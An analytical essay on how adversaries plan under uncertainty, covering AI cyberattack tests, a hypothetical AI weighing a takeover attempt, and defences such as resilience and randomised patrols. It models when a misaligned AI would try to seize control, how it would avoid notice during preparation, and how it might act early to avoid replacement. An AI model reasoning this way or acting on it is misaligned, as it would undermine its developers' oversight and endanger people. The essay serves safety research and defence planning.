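In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of AI attackers on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design and build. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), this network had no deliberately planted way in, unlike an earlier, weaker one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports median times and costs of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

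On unfamiliar ground, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, so they could work out a new route when one failed instead of preparing it beforehand. An attacker who can improvise a fallback need not risk exposure by preparing one for each of the plan's ten steps. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives similar evidence. In Irregular's test of complete attacks, which includes recovering from failed steps, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

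The AISI test provides much less evidence about surprise, because nobody was defending the network. Its computers had automated protection, but there was no security team and no human or AI response to incidents (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no real users, and the goal was narrow.

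An active defender could change the result a great deal. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance each hour of spotting the intruder and throwing it out. An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would then finish 20% of the time, and one as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run only 1% of the time. An attack as short as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, 5 hours and 18 minutes, would finish 57% of the time. Speed would help the attacker here, but a fast attack may also be easier to spot, and the test could not measure that tradeoff.

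A company can also run the same models against its own network at the same price as an attacker, as often as it likes and without hiding, and then fix what they find. Comparing $168 with five months of construction therefore doesn't show that attacking is far cheaper. The fixes may cost much more than the search, but a defender who tests first removes some weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

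### What decides who pays

Much depends on whether an attacker can try again. Suppose a crude attack works 5% of the time, while the ten-step plan without fallbacks works 60% of the time. After each failure, the attacker may be unable to continue because it has lost its people, access or secrecy.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Eventual success, crude attack | Eventual success, ten-step plan |
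|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 21% | 88% |
| 100% | 5% | 60% |

An attacker who loses nothing by failing can repeat a crude method until it works. Even with a 20% risk of being stopped after each failure, repetition raises the ten-step plan's chance of success to 88%, more than fallbacks achieve when 2% of steps suffer a common-cause failure. An attacker with only one attempt has to build all the robustness into the plan beforehand.

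The defender's ability to recover matters in the same way. A company that can restore its data from backups does not have to prevent every break-in. In the model with ten targets, halving the damage at every site reduces the expected loss as much as cutting the attacker's chance from 90% to 45%. Achieving the same reduction with guards alone would take 550 units instead of 100. Commanders who keep a reserve benefit similarly, because they can wait to see where the attack comes. If a single loss would be irreversible, backups and late reserves don't help, and the defender must again cover every approach.

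Secrecy usually burdens the attacker, but a defender can also use it. Suppose a guard makes a target completely safe and the defender can guard five targets out of ten. If the attacker can see the guards, it strikes an unguarded target and always succeeds. If the defender hides the guards and places them at random, the attacker succeeds half the time. The attacker then has to scout the targets or prepare for guards it cannot see, and either can expose it.

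Defenders benefit most from knowing their own systems when those systems are unusual. An attacker can practice in private on a widely used program, as the KataGo adversary did, but not easily on one factory's equipment or the habits of its staff. The advantage depends on keeping that knowledge current, since a company that has lost track of its own computers may know its network less well than a patient intruder does.

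A criminal group that sends the same old tool to thousands of companies gets many attempts, can usually recover from a failure and works on standard software, so its victims give up more for robustness than it does. A state that has to disable one heavily guarded plant by a certain date is in nearly the opposite position. It needs several routes that do not share a weakness, but each route adds to the risk of exposure, and a failure may put the defender permanently on alert. Such a state may do better not to attack at all.

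## Would a highly capable adversary prefer an adequate robust plan to the best one?

A state with one chance to disable a guarded plant has to decide which plan to use and whether to attack at all. A hypothetical AI that wanted to take control away from people would face the same two decisions. One argument about its choice of plan runs as follows:

1. The AI's model of the world is imperfect.
2. Failure would be very costly, and perhaps final.
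3. Success is a threshold. An AI that gains control gains little more by doing it faster or more neatly.
4. The AI will therefore choose the plan most likely to clear the threshold, even if another plan would do better under its nominal model.

### An imperfect model

Chaos, adaptive opponents and ordinary mistakes limit the foresight of any planner, however intelligent. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that societies are too complex for anyone to fully predict or control.

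Some writers who expect a superintelligence to win also accept that its model would be imperfect. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that a superintelligence would "overengineer its technology to work regardless of any lingering uncertainty". The website that used Stockfish as an example accompanies their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its page *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* describes a planner who cannot run every test and so designs for its ten best guesses at once. Suppose the best guess has a 25% chance of being right, and there is a 90% chance that one of the ten is right. A design tuned to the best guess then works 25% of the time, while one that works under all ten guesses works 90% of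 the time.

An AI would also have to doubt what it sees, because its developers control most of its information. According to *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from the research group Forethought, an AI in training would probably recognise that an apparent chance to take over might be a test. If it thinks a test is 20% likely, it cannot put its chance of success above 80%. Fallback plans would not raise that limit, because a test would defeat them all at once.

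### What failure costs

Some failures are worse than others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, compares an AI to an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system. She loses little if the hack fails unnoticed, but a lot if the police catch her.

An AI may also have little to lose. Forethought imagines one whose only goal is to make paperclips, a goal its developers never intended. If it pursued that goal openly, its developers would quickly modify it or shut it down, so it may see a failed rebellion as hardly worse than obedience.

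A highly capable AI adversary would still want a reliable plan if it had only one attempt. The severity of failure affects whether an attempt is worthwhile, but if every plan has the same two possible outcomes, success and failure, the best plan is the one most likely to succeed.

### Threshold or scale

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would ever be satisfied. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they point out that a person wants only so much oxygen but may always want to improve the world further, so the person's wants as a whole have no limit. An AI with many goals would likewise never have enough if just one of those goals had no limit. It might also never be certain that it had achieved a goal, and so keep using resources to become slightly more sure.

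The third premise can hold even if an AI's wants are unlimited, because an AI that wants everything still needs control first, and several plans might give it about the same amount of control. But some successful takeovers would be worth more to the AI than others. In an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith contrasts taking over a flourishing kingdom with taking over one that the conqueror had to destroy with nuclear weapons. An AI that needed help from other AIs with different values would probably also have to share what it won.

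Suppose a fast plan works 70% of the time and leads to a result worth 100, while a careful plan works 90% of the time and leads to a result worth 75. If failure is worth 0, the fast plan averages 70 and the careful one 67.5, so the AI chooses the fast plan. If failure is worth −100, the averages are 40 and 57.5, so it chooses the careful plan. The argument therefore needs only one of its last two premises. The AI prefers the more reliable plan if all successes are worth the same, however bad failure is, or if failure is bad enough, even when successes differ in value.

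This planner looks for the most reliable plan, whereas Simon's satisficer takes the first one that is good enough. A modest goal does not limit how far the planner will go. In an example from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI that only has to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to check and recheck that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith thinks the example shows how easy Bostrom assumes takeover to be. Someone who wanted one paperclip and a week with their family would stay at home and accept slightly less certainty about the paperclip.

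Developers might try to build a satisficer on purpose. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that such training would produce only "a surface patch". They argue that a lazy but very capable AI might build a harder-working one to do its job, and that companies would earn less from lazy AIs. Their main reason is that pushing hard toward a goal is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing a little and then stopping. They offer no experiment that tests this conjecture about minds in very capable AIs.

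### Optimal for which objective?

In the opening example with three states of the world, the tuned plan had the higher average score, but only the robust plan was certain to reach 60. The robust plan is therefore optimal for an AI that cares only about reaching 60, and that AI has no use for the 15 points the plan gives up under the nominal model.

The two plans are therefore optimal for different objectives. A highly capable adversary that chooses the robust plan is still optimising, but it includes its uncertainty in the calculation, so it isn't settling for second best. Robustness still takes time and resources, however, and may attract attention.

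Suppose a plan fails 40% of the time and each fallback halves the failure rate. Preparing a fallback takes a month, and each month there is a 5% or 10% chance that someone notices the preparations and stops them.

| Fallbacks | Success if nobody notices | Overall success, 5% monthly risk | Overall success, 10% monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 76% | 72% |
| 2 | 90% | 81.2% | 72.9% |
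| 3 | 95% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 79.4% | 64.0% |

The best number of fallbacks is three at the lower risk and two at the higher one. Even with two fallbacks, the AI cannot do better than 73% at the higher risk.

The calculation also covers only the surprises that the AI has listed. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an event it has not thought of, which would defeat every version of the plan. All the figures in the table then fall by a fifth, so the same plan is still best. At the higher risk, that is the plan with two fallbacks, but its chance of success drops from 73% to 58%, which could mean that no plan is worth trying.

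### When is an attempt worthwhile?

Let Q be the value that the AI places on carrying on without an attempt, S the value of success and F the value of failure. These numbers express only how strongly the AI prefers one outcome to another. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its average value is pS + (1 − p)F. The AI gains by trying when this is greater than Q, which means

p > (Q − F)/(S − F)

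With Q = 60, F = 0 and S = 100, p must exceed 0.6.

In Carlsmith's framework, four attitudes determine these values. *Satisfaction* is how much the AI likes its best option without a takeover, and *ambition* is how much it values the power it would gain. *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what a takeover would require it to do, such as lying, and *failure aversion* is how much it dislikes a failed attempt. One way to include inhibition is to subtract it from the value of success.

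| Case | Q | S | F | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 60 | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| More satisfied | 80 | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| More inhibited | 60 | 75 | 0 | 80% |
| More averse to failure | 60 | 100 | −100 | 80% |
| Expects to be shut down soon | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10% |

If inhibition lowers the value of success to 60 or less, the AI does not try at any odds.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to influence the decision. *Motivation control* shapes what an AI wants, and *option control* shapes what it can do, for example through better security that lowers p. Societies use both against crime, by teaching children that theft is wrong and by making it difficult. Carlsmith thinks writers on AI risk have focused too much on extreme cases, in which an AI is either perfectly trustworthy or unable to do harm regardless of what it wants.

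These attitudes matter much less when takeover is easy. If Q is 60 and F is 0, an AI with a 99% chance of success will try as long as success is worth more than 60.6. If F is −1,000, that threshold rises only to 70.7. With a 70% chance of success, the two thresholds are 86 and 514. An AI with many easy routes can also choose one that does not conflict with its inhibitions. Carlsmith concludes that the classic argument for expecting a takeover attempt depends heavily on assuming that the AI could succeed easily and in many ways.

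Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would be in that position if AI advanced extremely fast. But by then slightly weaker AIs would already have changed the world, and some of them might be helping to guard the new system. He is less hopeful about avoiding a broader danger, in which people stay in control only because several powerful AIs choose not to seek power or because people manage to restrict them.

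### Paying an AI to hold back

Developers could make an AI less likely to act against them by giving it something to lose. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when this is cheap, but warns that this would not hold back AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

Payment works badly if the AI is *risk-neutral*, meaning that it values every extra unit of resources equally. If such an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to hold back. Forethought therefore suggests training AIs to be *risk-averse*, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. In its main example, an AI with w dollars has utility

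u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This AI's utility is 0.63 for $100, 0.98 for $394 and almost exactly 1 for the universe. Suppose again that a takeover has a 50% chance of success and that failure leaves the AI with nothing. A takeover attempt then has an expected utility of 0.5. If the AI believes there is a 51% chance that the developers will pay as promised, an offer of x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 when x is more than 100 × ln 51, or about 393, so the AI would prefer an offer of $394 to attempting a takeover. That is about 10 cents a day for 11 years.

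This AI gains almost nothing from wealth beyond a few hundred dollars, so success for it is a threshold. Its most reliable adequate plan is to cooperate and take the money. Its level of risk aversion does not have to be precise. An AI whose utility levels off 10,000 times more slowly would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which Forethought says is much less than a day of superintelligent work would be worth.

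However, no payment can deter an AI that thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than the developers are to pay. If it puts those chances at 97% and 95%, it will choose the takeover. Forethought accepts that the method would fail with AIs that are nearly certain to win. It intends the method for earlier systems, which developers could pay to do safety research or to reveal that their goals are misaligned (different from the ones intended).

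Developers also cannot train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so its caution has to carry over from small gambles. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to be cautious when the stakes were low, then tested it on gambles with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger.

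| Method | Share of cautious choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Steering the model's internal activity | 39% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 52% |
| Training on example answers | about 70% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. Caution learned on small sums therefore carries over to some extent, but they acknowledge that a model that still gambles three times in ten is not a reliable safeguard. Choosing options in a benchmark is also very different from having a real opportunity to seize power.

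A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that AIs trained to be cautious would never make a clumsy early attempt that warned people, and would rebel only when nobody could stop them. Forethought replied that an AI that accepted payment to reveal its misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional pair of AIs. The first is misaligned but never sees an opportunity good enough to justify the risk of getting caught, so its developers never learn that it is misaligned. They deploy a more capable successor, which leads to a takeover. Redwood Research argues that a deal with the first AI could have prevented this. An AI that has not acted against its developers may be waiting for better odds.

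### Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would have such good odds of success that the bar for an adequate plan would hardly matter. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that they consider the outcome an easy call, even though much else about the future is hard to predict. On their website, *Will there be warning shots?* argues that an AI capable of becoming superintelligent and killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people a last chance to stop it.

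This argument adds one assumption to the case for robust planning, that the AI has a large enough margin to prepare for surprises at little sacrifice. Critics mostly dispute that assumption. Kraus argues that the obstacles in the book's fictional takeover are also opportunities for defenders, who could tighten security or use cheaper AIs to monitor the stronger one. Billions of other capable AI agents might exist by then, and some could help people resist. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people could not steer those agents well enough to keep them on humanity's side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another instead.

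Kraus also says that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect a clean break between AIs that people can safely study and the first AI that could defeat everyone. If ability rises gradually, there will be a period when AIs might succeed but are far from certain to, and their satisfaction, inhibitions and fear of failure would then matter a great deal. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, likewise criticizes the book for not fully explaining some of its premises.

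Neither side can measure the chance of success, because no superintelligence exists. Both can agree that one would plan for surprise, but they disagree about how much this would hinder it. That depends on its opponents' strength as well as its own intelligence.

### Adversaries who gamble anyway

Carlsmith assumes that the AI estimates its chances fairly accurately, but an AI that picks the most promising of many plans will tend to overestimate that plan's chances, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Suppose it considers ten plans that would each work 55% of the time, and its independent estimates have a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest estimate averages about 63%. If holding back is as good for the AI as a 60% chance of success, it will usually go ahead, although the plan it picks has only a 55% chance. It could correct for this by shrinking its estimates, but it would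 have no record of similar attempts to show by how much. KataGo was confident in games that it lost to cyclic attacks, so very strong play does not guarantee good estimates.

An AI may also have to act before it is ready. Suppose it has a 70% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance in a year, but its developers might replace it first, an outcome it considers as bad as failure. Waiting is better only if it is more than about 78% likely to survive the year. If it is 85% likely to survive, waiting gives it a 76.5% chance of success overall, but if it is 75% likely, waiting gives it only 67.5%. Rival AIs that are catching up create the same pressure to act early.

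Early, visible attempts are therefore most likely to come from AIs that are short of time or too weak to judge their chances well. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect any AI disaster that serves as a warning to come from a much less capable system. They fear that people would draw the wrong lesson, for example that AI needs to be more intelligent.

Some goals make it worth acting even when failure is likely. If a risk-neutral AI expects to control a millionth of the universe by cooperating, and nothing if it fails, it will attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is greater than one in a million. Although it accepts low odds when deciding whether to act, it will still choose the most reliable plan it can find, as long as the plans lead to equally good results.

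Other goals favour a risky plan over a reliable one. Suppose one plan is certain to produce a result worth 70, and another has a 20% chance of producing one worth 100 and otherwise achieves nothing. An AI that counts anything below 90 as failure will choose the second plan, because the first can never succeed. Leela sets traps in handicap games for a similar reason.

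## How much of a capable adversary's advantage survives when it must allow for surprise?

An adversary that wants a reliable plan has to give up some of its advantage to get one. How much this weakens it depends mostly on how large its advantage was to begin with.

### A model of margins

Suppose a plan takes 100 units of money, computing power, equipment or other resources if everything goes as the adversary assumes, and 130 if it has to survive surprise. The price of robustness is then 30 units.

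| Adversary's resources | Left after the optimal plan | Left after the robust plan | Realistic choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 short | 40 short | Wait or give up |
| 120 | 20 | 10 short | Gamble or wait |
| 140 | 40 | 10 | Robust plan, with little to spare |
| 200 | 100 | 70 | Robust plan, with plenty to spare |

Suppose an adversary needs 100 units to succeed if nothing unexpected happens and 130 to succeed despite a surprise. If the chance of a surprise is 40%, an adversary with 120 units can gamble that none occurs and succeed 60% of the time. An adversary with 200 units can commit the extra 30 and succeed either way, so it keeps most of its advantage. The extra requirement decides the outcome only for adversaries with between 100 and 130 units, so it matters most when the two sides are close.

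Waiting helps only if the adversary gains faster than the defenders do. If it gains 5 units a month and the defenders' improvements raise the robust plan's requirement by 3 a month, the adversary with 120 units closes its 10-unit gap in five months. If the requirement also rises by 5 a month, the gap stays at 10 units.

The adversary also has to estimate the 130 units it needs, which makes a narrow margin less valuable. Suppose the estimate is right on average, with a standard error of 20 units. An adversary with 140 units then has only a 69% chance of having enough, while one with 160 has a 93% chance and one with 200 is almost certain to have enough.

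Thirty percent is a large penalty for robustness compared with most of those that operations researchers have measured, but the planners in those studies mostly faced nature, not an opponent. Human defenders can deliberately increase the penalty by making the adversary's situation more uncertain. If a robust plan then needs 220 units, an adversary with 200 has to gamble or wait as well.

The model simplifies by treating all resources as interchangeable, but an adversary with ten times the computing power it needs may still have no way into a particular building.

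### Which advantages does surprise erode?

A capable adversary loses the most advantage when it relies on a fine-tuned plan made far in advance. Suppose a better planner predicts each step of a plan correctly 95% of the time and a worse planner 90%. Neither can change the plan once it starts, and one wrong prediction ruins it.

| Steps fixed in advance | Better planner succeeds | Worse planner succeeds | Difference |
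|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| 50 | 8% | 0.5% | 7 points |
| 100 | 0.6% | about 0% | 0.6 points |

Better foresight helps most with plans of medium length. At 50 steps the better planner is still about 15 times as likely to succeed, but it fails 92% of the time, which makes the plan of little use to anyone who has only one attempt.

Speed becomes more valuable when surprises are common. If a planner loses 1 unit an hour from each surprise until it responds, it loses 10 units from ten surprises when it responds in an hour and 240 when it takes a day. A fast adversary therefore gives up less performance to be robust. But to respond quickly, it must see what has gone wrong and be free to act, and an adversary in hiding may lack both that information and that freedom.

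Extra resources keep their value because they can serve as a reserve against almost any surprise. A larger group also keeps its advantage if its members fail independently. Twenty independent attempts that each have a 10% chance of success give an 88% chance of at least one success. If the attempts come from twenty copies of one AI that all make the same mistakes, the chance stays near 10%.

### Does intelligence help with long-range strategy?

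In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that superior intelligence gives little advantage in long-range strategy. They accept that an AI with long-term goals might one day far outperform today's people in many fields. But they argue that its opponents would be people with their own AI tools, including many that carry out short tasks and have no long-term goals. They compare a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers to a firm run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would have a large advantage.

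The main argument is that forecasts get worse with distance into the future, until a simple rule of thumb does as well as the most sophisticated model, as in weather and economic forecasting. A second argument is that long-range strategy is hard to learn. An AI that is rewarded only at the end of a long series of actions, any of which can lead to a dead end, seldom gets useful feedback.

Barak and Edelman support the argument with the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the company heads earned three times as much. They reason that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

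This evidence is weak. A reader commenting on *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that if success depends on anything besides intelligence, people chosen for success will be less intelligent on average than people chosen for intelligence alone. If success depends equally on nine unrelated traits, including intelligence, and companies pick the top 0.1% of people overall, those people will average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. The scores also don't cover anyone far beyond the human range.

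In the LessWrong discussion, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected to the argument about forecasts. She wrote that chaos erases the effect of a starting position only in systems that stay within bounds, whereas wealth and technology have kept growing. The reply was that a simple forecast captures such growth about as well as a complex one. Even if so, an adversary needs only the simple forecast to know that money and computing power will be useful later. Gathering them is a robust plan because it helps in most futures.

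Another reader thought a superintelligence with no advantage in long plans would choose short ones, such as breaking into large numbers of computers. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over a simulated company network, which is a short task by Barak and Edelman's standards. An adversary with such skills could do a lot of damage, but defenders can use short-term AI too. The objections weaken this part of the essay's argument less than its claim about company heads.

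Chess gives human leaders reason to doubt that they will stay useful alongside AI. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a person and a chess program used to beat programs playing alone, but major tournaments for such teams seem to have ended after programs became much stronger, presumably because the human added nothing. They think real-world strategy is different because it is much less predictable than chess. Nobody has tested this with competing firms, so it remains a judgment.

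Barak and Edelman also hoped that developers could extract powerful short-term tools from an AI with long-term goals. Edelman later agreed in a LessWrong reply that this would probably be extremely hard. Defenders may therefore have to build their tools separately and make sure they work as intended.

### Making society harder to damage

If an adversary keeps its speed and technical skill, defenders can still try to limit what its attacks achieve. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want *resilience*, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, to become central to managing AI risk. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, in which case training models to behave well and keeping them out of the wrong hands would not be enough. They describe resilience as the most neglected defence.

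In the margin model, resilience raises the resources that every plan needs, including plans the defenders have not imagined. Suppose an attacker uses 2 units of resources a day to keep a hospital network down. If the hospitals can work on paper for 15 days, the attacker needs 30 more units to do serious harm, however it broke in.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI. This slows both the benefits of AI and the defenders. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which also argues for resilience, acknowledges that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. If an attacker's capability grows by 5 units a month, and hospitals and power companies raise the capability needed for an attack by 2 units a month, resilience only delays the attack.

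The same essay reports the critic Thompson's objection that AI may bring dangers unknown even to its developers. After eight technology companies and the US government urged a rapid move to new encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly warned in *AI #197* (2026) that AI will gain abilities nobody had thought to list, some with terrifying consequences. This is a good reason to take general precautions, such as backups, rather than rely on a list of expected attacks, but it also means that some of those precautions will fail.

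Other critics doubt that resilience could be enough against a very capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes AI as transformative but "normal", comparable to electricity. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy, and denies that people could control an AI safely without also aligning its goals. In the margin model, the two sides disagree about the adversary's resources. Thirty extra units stop an adversary with 140 units but hardly affect one with 1,000. Resilience also helps much less if the first loss is irreversible.

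Resilience may not stay neglected. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. That commitment does not yet protect institutions such as hospitals, and society's ability to cope has had little real testing. Mowshowitz observes in *AI #192* (2026) that friendly security testers were behind most of the important recent hacks, so the lack of major damage is weak evidence of resilience. The consultant Mark Neely accepts in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (2026) that hurried reform is also dangerous, because an organisation may remove a control that it later needs.

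### Patrols that an attacker cannot predict

Defenders can also make an attack harder to plan by choosing some of their actions at random. Suppose police have one patrol for two airport terminals. An attacker gains 10 from striking terminal A or 4 from striking terminal B if the terminal is unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded.

| Patrol rule | Attacker's average gain at A | Attacker's average gain at B |
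|---|---|---|
| Always at A | 0 | 4 |
| A or B with equal chances | 5 | 2 |
| A on 71% of days, B on 29% | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The attacker will choose the better terminal, so it gains 4 if the police always guard A, 5 if they choose by a fair coin flip, and 2.9 if they use the best rule. The coin flip is worse for the police than always guarding A because it leaves the more valuable terminal open half the time. The best rule makes both terminals equally attractive to the attacker.

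This is a *Stackelberg security game*, in which the defender first commits to a set of odds and the attacker then responds. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), the usual method assumes that the attacker observes the odds and responds optimally. Even an attacker with unlimited intelligence could therefore gain no more than 2.9 on average in the example, as long as it cannot learn where the patrol is on a given day. Few other defences keep their full value against a more intelligent opponent.

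Random patrols also raise the attacker's price of robustness, because it has to prepare for meeting the police wherever it goes.

### What happened when police and rangers tried it

A research group that includes the computer scientist Milind Tambe has built several such systems. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first, which Los Angeles airport police used for ten years from 2007. Police seized significantly more guns and drugs after adopting it. The US air marshals, who guard passenger flights, have used a similar system since 2009, and the Coast Guard adopted one for ports and ferries.

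These results come from the systems' own designers, and most are hard to interpret. The airport figures have no comparison group, and drug seizures don't measure how many attacks were prevented. After the Coast Guard changed its patrols, it reported more illicit activity in the port without using more boats. Its crews probably noticed more, but crime may also have increased. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) explains that researchers could not run controlled experiments against real terrorists.

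Fare evasion on the Los Angeles rail system allowed a better test, because it happens every day. The first random schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, who could not get back on schedule. The researchers then added feedback, building a version that told officers what to do next from wherever they were. In a 21-day trial in 2013, officers using it caught significantly more evaders than officers using the existing method. This is good evidence that the approach works against many small offenders, but the trial didn't test it against an adversary who spends months studying the patrols.

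Perrault and colleagues also describe tests in wildlife parks. Over eight months in a Ugandan park, rangers found ten times as many poachers' snares per kilometre in areas that a computer model had rated high-threat as in areas it had rated low-threat. This shows that defenders can predict habitual attackers from past records. The test did not cover randomisation, and poachers who learned how the model worked might move their snares.

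### Allowing for mistakes about the attacker

A defender's plan can also be brittle if it depends on how the attacker thinks. In the earlier exercise, four targets were worth the same to the defender but 4, 8, 12 and 16 points to the attacker, and the defender's tuned plan left the 4-point target unguarded.

Suppose the attacker may instead choose any target less than 4 points worse for it than its best one, because it miscalculates or has information the defender lacks. The defender can then look for the plan with the smallest worst-case loss.

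| Units on the 16-, 12-, 8- and 4-point targets | Success of an attacker who calculates exactly | Worst case if the attacker may misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 75% | 75% |
| 54, 38, 8, 0 | 46% | 100% |
| 37.5, 37.5, 25, 0 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The third plan gives up about 16 points of protection against an attacker who calculates perfectly, but it avoids a disaster against one who doesn't. It still leaves the 4-point target open, so it fails if the attacker errs by more than the defender allowed for. In the airport example, by contrast, the police lose exactly what the attacker gains, and their guarantee holds whatever the attacker believes.

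*Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) describes the Coast Guard's system as one of the first deployed systems to assume an imperfectly rational attacker. *Human-Agent Decision-making* reports that such models improved the defenders' results in the Los Angeles field experiments. A superintelligence might make fewer mistakes than a fare evader, but defenders would know even less about its goals.

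### Diversity, reserves and their costs

Defenders can also use different systems so that one flaw doesn't expose them all. Suppose an adversary has to shut down at least 60 of 100 power companies, and has a 50% chance of finding a usable flaw in any one control system. If all the companies use the same system, it succeeds half the time. If they are split equally among four unrelated systems, it needs flaws in at least three, and its chance falls to 31%. But its chance of shutting down at least 25 companies rises from 50% to 94%. Diversity therefore makes small losses more common and total losses rarer, which suits defenders who can recover from small losses.

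A reserve affects the adversary's planning in a similar way. If defenders can send 30 units to any of three sites, the adversary has to bring 30 more units wherever it attacks. Getting the same effect from fixed guards would take 90 units. The reserve is useless if the attack ends before help arrives, which is a serious weakness against an AI that works much faster than people.

Unpredictability reduces defenders' performance too. If the airport police were certain that the attacker would strike A, they could guard it every day and hold the attacker's gain to 0 instead of 2.9. Using four different control systems requires four sets of spare parts and trained staff.

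Defenders also need to be predictable in some respects. Paying an AI to hold back works only if the AI trusts its developers to pay. A developer could inspect at random and still make its promises easy to verify, but an AI that has been deceived in many tests may doubt both the inspections and the promises.

### When defenders have comparable AI

The adversary's margin depends on what the defenders can do, so defenders with comparable AI can remove much of it. Suppose the defenders' AI finds flaws, watches networks and repairs damage so well that a robust plan needs 260 units instead of 130. The adversary with 200 units, which previously had 70 to spare, is now 60 short.

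An adversary also benefits from getting a model first, because a defender who receives it six months later lacks comparable AI until then. If the adversary gains 5 units a month, that head start is worth 30 units, the whole price of robustness in the original example. Mowshowitz suggests in *AI #197* that some of AI's unforeseen abilities would be more frightening if the American companies that keep their strongest models closed did not have a large lead.

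If defenders use a copy of the adversary itself, the adversary can work out what the copy would do by considering what it would do in the same position, and can test its ideas in private, as the KataGo attackers did. Random choices restore some protection if the adversary cannot read or influence them. An AI that maintains the defenders' software might be able to do both.

Comparable AI also helps defenders only if it works and stays on their side. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to American infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. Suppose the adversary with 200 units faces defenders whose AI fails 10% of the time, and the number of units it needs falls back to 130 whenever the AI fails. The adversary then succeeds 10% of the time. Adding a second, equally reliable AI that could do the whole job alone cuts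 this to 1% if the two fail independently. If a shared flaw disables both 5% of the time, the adversary's chance stays at 5% or more.
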